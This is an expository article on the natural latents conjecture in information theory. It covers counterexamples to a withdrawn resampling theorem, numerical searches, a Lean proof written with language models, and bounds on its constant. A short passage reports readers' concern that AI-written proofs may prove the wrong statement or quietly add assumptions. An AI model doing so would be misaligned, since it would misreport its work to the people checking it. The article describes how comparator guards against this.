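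Replacing KL divergences with distances is accurate only if the *ratio* of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1. The shrinking step does not bring the ratio closer to 1. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, shrinking both by a factor of a million makes the difference negligible, but the first is still five times the second.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, in which the resampled error was more than ten times the larger of the original two. They had at first suspected a numerical error, and confirmed the result with software that calculates to arbitrary precision. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar cases in their own searches and had dismissed them as numerical error. They then worked out a more extreme version, recorded in the discussion below *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. All three variables are binary:

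| X1 | X2 | Probability | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 with equal chance |
| 1 | 1 | almost 1/2 | almost always 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 × 10^−83 | 0, except once in 20 million |

The remaining combination, X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, is rarer still and hardly affects the result.

The original redundancy errors come almost entirely from the third row. An observer who knows only that X2 is 0 gives Λ a 50% chance of being 0. Learning that X1 is 1 tells the observer that Λ is almost certainly 0, a gain of one bit of information. Averaged over all cases, this redundancy error is about 2 × 10^−83 bits, and the other is much smaller.

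Resampling the latent from X2 makes Λ′ a fair coin in the third row. An observer who knows only that X1 is 1 is almost certain that Λ′ is 0, because X2 is almost certainly 1 as well. But in this row Λ′ is 1 half the time, and the observer gave that outcome a probability of about 2 × 10^−83, which corresponds to about 275 bits of surprise. The average error for the row is therefore about 137 bits instead of one. This makes the resampled latent's error about 137 times the original, which exceeds the theorem's bound of nine times.

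The theorem would still be false with any larger constant factor. Let r be the odds of Λ being 0 rather than 1 in the third row, here 20 million. As the rare probabilities shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, the ratio of the resampled error to the sum of the original errors approaches 5(r+1)/11. That is about nine million for these odds, and it grows without limit as r increases.

In this example the latent has a large mediation error, so it isn't a good natural latent, but the example still refutes the theorem, which assumed only redundancy. The old bound also fails when the mediation error is included. Gillen and Harwood found a case where the resampled error was 9.77 times the largest of all three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical tests had earlier suggested that it would never exceed the sum.

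The merging argument still held for a latent that satisfied one redundancy condition exactly, but resampling was no longer guaranteed to produce such a latent with small errors. Wentworth and Lorell initially thought there was an over 80 percent chance that this was a fatal flaw for a large part of their theory. Gillen and Harwood were more optimistic about the conjecture itself. They had spent a week looking for counterexamples and found no distribution whose best deterministic error was more than twice its best stochastic error.

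### What could be salvaged

Within days, Wentworth and Lorell had proved a weaker result about applying the two redundancy conditions one after the other. Let P be the original distribution. Draw a new latent from X2, which gives a distribution Q(X,Λ) = P(X)P(Λ|X2), and then redraw that latent from X1, which gives R(X,Λ) = P(X)Q(Λ|X1). The result is that

D(P‖R) ≤ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1).

In words, imposing both conditions in turn moves the distribution no further from the original than the sum of the two original errors. To prove this, we write D(P‖R) as the sum of I(Λ;X2|X1) and the average KL divergence between P(Λ|X1) and Q(Λ|X1). P(Λ|X1) is an average of P(Λ|X1,X2) over X2, and Q(Λ|X1) is an average of P(Λ|X2) with the same weights. Averaging both distributions this way cannot increase the KL divergence, so the second term is at most I(Λ;X1|X2).

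The failed theorem needed a bound on D(Q‖R), the redundancy error of the resampled latent itself. Unlike D(P‖R), this error is averaged over outcomes drawn from Q rather than P. In the counterexample, R assigns almost no probability to the combination of X1 = 1 and a latent value of 1. This combination almost never happens under P, so D(P‖R) stays small. Under Q it happens in half of the third-row cases, and in each one the log ratio of Q to R is hundreds of bits.

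Lorell instead changed the measure of error. On 31 October 2025 he proved that resampling does preserve all three conditions under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Each resampled error is at most five times the sum of the original three. The counterexample does not apply under this measure, because an outcome that has zero probability under one distribution still has half its probability from the other under the average, and so adds at most one bit to the error. But the merging argument depended on the exact form of the KL errors, and the translation theorem uses conditional entropies. The original conjecture therefore remained open, and Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure.

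### Gillen and Harwood's numerical study

By January 2026, Gillen and Harwood had neither a proof nor a counterexample, but they had more evidence that the conjecture was true. For a given distribution of the observables, they used numerical optimisation to find the latent of each kind, stochastic and deterministic, with the smallest sum of errors, and compared the two. The bounty had asked about each error separately, but a constant factor for one measure implies a constant factor for the other, and the two factors can differ by up to three times.

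Their deterministic benchmarks were very simple. One was the constant latent, which costs I(X1;X2). The others were copies of an observable, which mediate perfectly: copying X1 costs H(X1|X2), and copying X2 costs H(X2|X1). Every distribution therefore has a deterministic natural latent with a total error of at most

min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

The constant is the better choice when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy is better when they nearly determine each other.

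Gillen and Harwood got furthest with two fair bits, where only the rate of agreement can vary. The largest ratio they found was 1.818, when the bits agree 89 percent of the time. At that point, a constant and a copy of either bit all have an error of exactly half a bit, while the best stochastic latent has an error of only about 0.275 bits. When the bits agree, this latent takes their common value about 95 percent of the time, and when they disagree, it is a fair coin flip. As agreement increases, the best stochastic latent changes gradually, but the best deterministic latent switches abruptly from a constant to a copy of one bit, and the ratio is largest at that switch.

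They derived a formula for the stochastic latent in this case and proved that it is a local minimum of the total error for every level of agreement. They believed it was also the global minimum but did not prove this, and they considered only latents with two values. A better stochastic latent would make the true ratio higher than 1.818.

The ratio is also higher under the bounty's measure, which is the largest single error. A reader of the bounty announcement had earlier studied two fair bits that agree about 90 percent of the time. The best deterministic latent this reader found records whether both bits are 1. Its largest error is about 0.24 bits, compared with 0.09 for a stochastic latent of the kind just described. The ratio of about two and a half is still within the range that Wentworth and Lorell had said they would accept.

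For other distributions, Gillen and Harwood relied on searches alone. Varying how often each bit is 1 did not produce a worse ratio. They also ran tens of hours of automated searches, including a long one over observables with three values each. In that search, one optimiser chose the distributions and another looked for the best latents. The highest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few larger ones that occurred because the second optimiser had failed to find the best latents.

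The three-valued result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search missed the true maximum. A two-valued observable is a three-valued one whose third value never occurs, so the maximum for three values must be at least the 1.818 already found for two, and the search found only smaller ratios. Gillen and Harwood noted that the optimiser got stuck more often as the number of values grew. Their searches could not rule out much larger ratios for observables with many values.

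They also looked for a general proof. If every stochastic natural latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)], the constant and copying latents would be enough to prove the conjecture. A reader showed that no such fraction exists. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is both a stochastic and a deterministic natural latent, with zero error. The constant latent has an error of k bits because it omits the shared half, and a copy of either string also has an error of k bits because it includes an unshared half. The block example is the case k = 1.

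These strings have a perfect deterministic latent, so they are consistent with the conjecture. But they show that a proof must also use latents that keep part of an observable and discard the rest. The fair-bit case does not reveal this, because a single bit has no parts to separate.

Another attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Since KL divergence is convex, the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its components. The conjecture also needs a limit on how far below that average the mixture's error can fall. Gillen and Harwood could derive only limits with a fixed additive term, which became useless as the stochastic error approached zero. They had no good leads for a general proof, but thought an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

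## The computer-checked proof of August 2026 and its consequences

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof that the conjecture is true. Language models wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many possible values. It provides a constant C and, for each such pair, a function Γ of the observables such that every latent Λ satisfies

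I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)].

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. C does not depend on the distribution or on how many values the observables have.

A single Γ can serve for every Λ because a deterministic latent amounts to a way of sorting the combinations of X1 and X2 into groups. There are finitely many ways to do this, so one of them has the lowest total error. Unlike the withdrawn 2025 proof, the theorem does not assume that every combination has positive probability. That assumption had excluded cases like the block example. The theorem does not cover continuous measurements, but it applies once an observer rounds them, and finer rounding does not increase C.

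### Did Lean prove the right statement?

Lorell spent about a month trying ways to use language models for the proof. He did not write the argument out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company", and said he had not gone through its internals carefully. A reader asked why such a simple statement seemed to have no common-sense proof. Lorell had no explanation, but he hoped a shorter proof would provide one.

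Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to do the same thing. The model claimed a similar result with a large constant. When asked to formalize it in Lean, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times but never finished, and the researcher gave up. A prose argument from the same model would have been very hard to judge.

According to its documentation, Lean can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended. The documentation puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code meant to deceive the user. One reader of Lorell's announcement raised the concern that the proof might be of the wrong statement, and another said that models sometimes add assumptions that make a proof easier.

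The best answer came from a reader who had written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, without AI. A small amount of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of this version. The reader then ran it through comparator, a tool that the Lean project recommends for high-risk cases. A person writes the intended theorem in a trusted environment, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it in Lean's core checker, and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem. Readers then have to trust only the checker and a short statement that they can read.

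### The size of the constant

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. A contributor working with Claude Fable reduced it to 698, and a later submission reduced it to 96. The proof of 698 uses maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. For finite observables, it equals 1 exactly when some non-constant function of X1 always agrees with a function of X2, as the block label does, so it is a natural measure of how close a distribution is to having blocks.

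Lorell expected the best possible C to be about 1.838, which kept appearing in his tests and is close to the ratio of 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found. A contributor suspected that it was higher and raised the lower bound to 1.948, so for some distribution, the best deterministic latent has at least 1.948 times the total error of the best stochastic one. The earlier numerical searches had missed the worst case, and the best possible C is between 1.948 and 96.

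The table below shows what different values of C guarantee when a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits. The last column converts C to the form of the original bounty, which had a separate bound for each error. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so no deterministic error exceeds 3Cε.

| C | Guaranteed deterministic total, in bits | Bound on each error |
|---|---|---|
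| 1771 | 1.771 | 5313ε |
| 698 | 0.698 | 2094ε |
| 96 | 0.096 | 288ε |
| 1.948 (lower bound) | 0.0019 | 5.8ε |

The withdrawn proof had promised 9ε for each error. The new theorem would match that if C were 3.

Whether a constant of 96 is good enough depends on the observables. The total errors of a constant latent and a copy of X1 add up to H(X1), so one of the two always has a total error of at most half of H(X1). For a pair of bits, this guarantees an error of at most half a bit without the new result. The new result improves on that bound only when the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.005 bits, or below 0.0003 bits with the original constant of 1771.

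The theorem adds nothing for two batches of 1,000 coin flips. The bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so the theorem's bound is about 96 bits, while a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. The frequency of heads, rounded to sixteenths, has a total error of 1.3 bits, far below the bound. At the other extreme, the million-bit channel has a stochastic error of about 2^−30 bits, and even 1771 times that is negligible. The theorem's present constant is already sufficient for large systems whose parts share a great deal of information almost perfectly.

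Lorell's first priority was to lower C to between 2 and 5, partly to understand the theorem better. If the true value is close to 2, he expected a proof that gives C = 500 to use steps that reveal little about why the theorem holds.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

Summing the errors allows one kind of error to replace another. A stochastic latent might mediate perfectly while all its deterministic counterparts mediate less well, as with the coin's bias and its rounded frequencies. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy error is at most a constant multiple of the stochastic redundancy error.

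A reader posted a counterexample found by Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The two share 0.531 bits of information, and each leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. The stochastic latent equals X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99 percent of 0.531, or 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 1 percent of 0.469, or 0.0047 bits.

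A constant latent now fails the mediation requirement, since its error of 0.531 bits is slightly too high. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. This follows from picturing the four combinations of X1 and X2 as the corners of a square, where neighbouring corners share the value of one observable. A latent that isn't constant must change value along at least two sides of the square. Along each of those sides, an observer who knows only the shared value can't tell which of the two values the latent has, which adds half of 0.469 bits to the error. A latent that copies X1 reaches this minimum.

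The deterministic redundancy error is therefore 100 times the stochastic one. If the latent revealed X1 with probability 0.001 instead, the ratio would be 1,000, so no constant bounds the ratio.

This example doesn't contradict the summed theorem because the stochastic latent is a random mixture of two deterministic ones, the constant and the copy. Its total error, 0.530 bits, is the weighted average of their totals, 0.531 and 0.469, so it can't be lower than both. Under the stronger requirement, the mixture can meet a mediation target between the mediation errors of the two while rarely incurring the copy's error, whereas a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

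The failure also depends on an exact target. If the deterministic latent's mediation error could be 2 percent higher than the stochastic one's, the constant would qualify again and would have no redundancy error. Versions that allow mediation to worsen by a fixed factor could still be true, as could a version that gives mediation more or less weight in the sum, with one value of C for all weights.

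### More than two observables

A contributor working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 extended the theorem to any number of observables, again with a proof in Lean. The constant in this version depends on the number of observables. The first proof covered only weak redundancy, in which all the observables but one are enough to determine the latent. The contributor then added strong redundancy, in which any single observable is enough, and all the cases in between.

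For repeated coin flips, only weak redundancy is realistic, and its summed errors are not small. Leaving out one of 1,000 flips loses about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias. There is one such condition for each flip, so the errors add up to about 0.7 bits, before multiplying by any constant.

One way around this is to group the parts of the system into two halves. When Wentworth and Lorell found in 2023 that their error bounds grew with the size of the system, they suggested looking for latents that can be recovered from either half. The two halves then count as two observables, so the constant of 96 applies however many parts each half contains. The resulting latent must explain the dependence between the halves, but it may leave dependence within each half unexplained.

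### What deterministic latents can now replace

The main consequence is that the deterministic definition loses little generality, contrary to what Wentworth and Lorell once feared. The proof shows that any pair of finite observables with a sufficiently good stochastic natural latent also has a good deterministic one, to which their translation theorem applies directly.

Suppose some stochastic latent has a total error of S, and Alice and Bob each pick a deterministic latent with a total error of at most CS. The entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the sum of her redundancy errors and his mediation error. The same bound holds with their roles swapped. Together, the two bounds use each of the six errors once, so the two conditional entropies add up to at most 2CS. If S is 0.001 bits and C is 96, that is about 0.19 bits. Neither agent needs to know which stochastic latent achieved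 S.

Stochastic natural latents remain useful as a test on data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the withdrawn proof, proposed searching datasets for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of them is then a stochastic natural latent of the other two. The test requires computing only three conditional mutual informations, without searching over possible latents. The plan was then to look for the deterministic relationship behind each triple that passed, and the new theorem guarantees that one exists.

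With the present constant, though, the test needs a lot of data, because estimates of mutual information from a finite sample tend to be too high. For three binary variables that pass the test perfectly, the three estimates add up to about 4.3/N bits on average, where N is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples that is 0.0043 bits, and multiplying by the constant, 96, gives 0.41 bits, barely below the half bit available without the test.

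The result also connects the stochastic definition to Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which builds on the link between entropy and compression. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains that the entropy of a variable is close to the average length of its shortest encoding. The theory scores a set of latents by the number of bits needed to describe them, so it penalises any randomness that the observables do not determine. In a perfect condensation, every latent is a function of each single observable it contributes to, which is deterministic redundancy.

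A March 2026 comparison of the two theories showed how to turn a deterministic natural latent into an approximate condensation. For two observables, the latent is the part they share, and each observable supplies its own remainder. Describing X1 this way takes H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) bits, which is H(Λ|X1) more than the minimum, H(X1). Describing both observables takes H(Λ|X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ) bits more than the minimum. Both excesses are at most the latent's total deterministic error. The construction did not work for stochastic latents in general, because appending a fair coin to the latent would add a full bit to each excess. The August theorem implies that whenever a stochastic latent has total error S, there is a condensation within CS bits of the minimum.

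Opinions differ on how much the result matters. In 2025, when they believed they had a proof, Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. The contributor who had proposed the fixed-mediation version enjoyed the problem but did not think it particularly important to the broader agenda compared with much else. There is a good case for that view, because the translation theorem never depended on the conjecture and still requires the agents to make the same predictions about the same observables.

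### Existence, computation and maximal redunds

The theorem compares stochastic and deterministic natural latents for a given pair of observables, so it gives no useful guarantee when the best stochastic latent is poor. Whether the environments that people and AI systems learn from contain good natural latents remains an empirical question.

The theorem also doesn't give a practical way to compute Γ. Trying every grouping works only for very small observables. The block example has eight combinations of values and 4,140 ways to group them. Two observables with ten values each can have 100 combinations, which gives about 5 × 10^115 groupings. Lorell listed a constructive proof, which would give a method for building the latent, among his hopes for future work.

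In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had offered a second $500 bounty on a stronger conjecture that would have helped with computation. The conjecture was that any two observables have a maximal redund, one that contains nearly all the information about the observables that any other redund contains. They also wanted the observables together to nearly determine the maximal redund, and all its errors to be at most a small multiple of the error allowed for the other redunds.

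The stronger conjecture would have implied the August theorem. A stochastic natural latent is itself a redund, so a maximal redund would contain everything the latent reveals about X1 and X2, and would therefore mediate nearly as well. The observables would also nearly determine the maximal redund, so it would be a deterministic natural latent. If the conjecture were true, a maximal redund would exist even for observables with no good natural latent, which the theorem does not cover.

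In the exact case, a maximal redund always exists. A value of X1 is linked to a value of X2 if the two can occur together. An exact redund must have the same distribution at both ends of a link, and therefore throughout any group of values connected by links. The group's label then contains everything that any exact redund reveals. In the block example, the group's label is the block label.

The approximate version fails, however, at least with a fixed multiple. A reader of the bounty announcement submitted a counterexample in which X1 is a long string of random bits and X2 is a copy that is occasionally blank. If X1 has 1,000 bits and X2 is blank one time in a million, each bit of X1 is a redund with an error of a millionth of a bit, because X2 reveals it except when blank. A maximal redund must therefore contain nearly all the information in every bit.

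If the latent still contains the whole string when X2 is blank, X2 lacks all 1,000 bits, and the error is 1,000 times that of a single bit. If the latent leaves the string out in those cases, someone who knows X1 can learn from it whether X2 was blank. This information averages about 21 millionths of a bit, or 21 times the error of a single bit. Longer strings and rarer blanks increase both ratios without limit.

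The August theorem is unaffected, because it compares the total errors of whole latents. In this example X2 is itself a deterministic natural latent, with a total error of 21 millionths of a bit. The maximal redund is a problem because it has to combine many redunds, each with its own small error, while the limit on its own error stays at a fixed multiple of the error allowed for one redund. Another reader, who had run into the same problem with many independent noisy bits, suggested letting the limit grow with the amount of shared information a redund contains.
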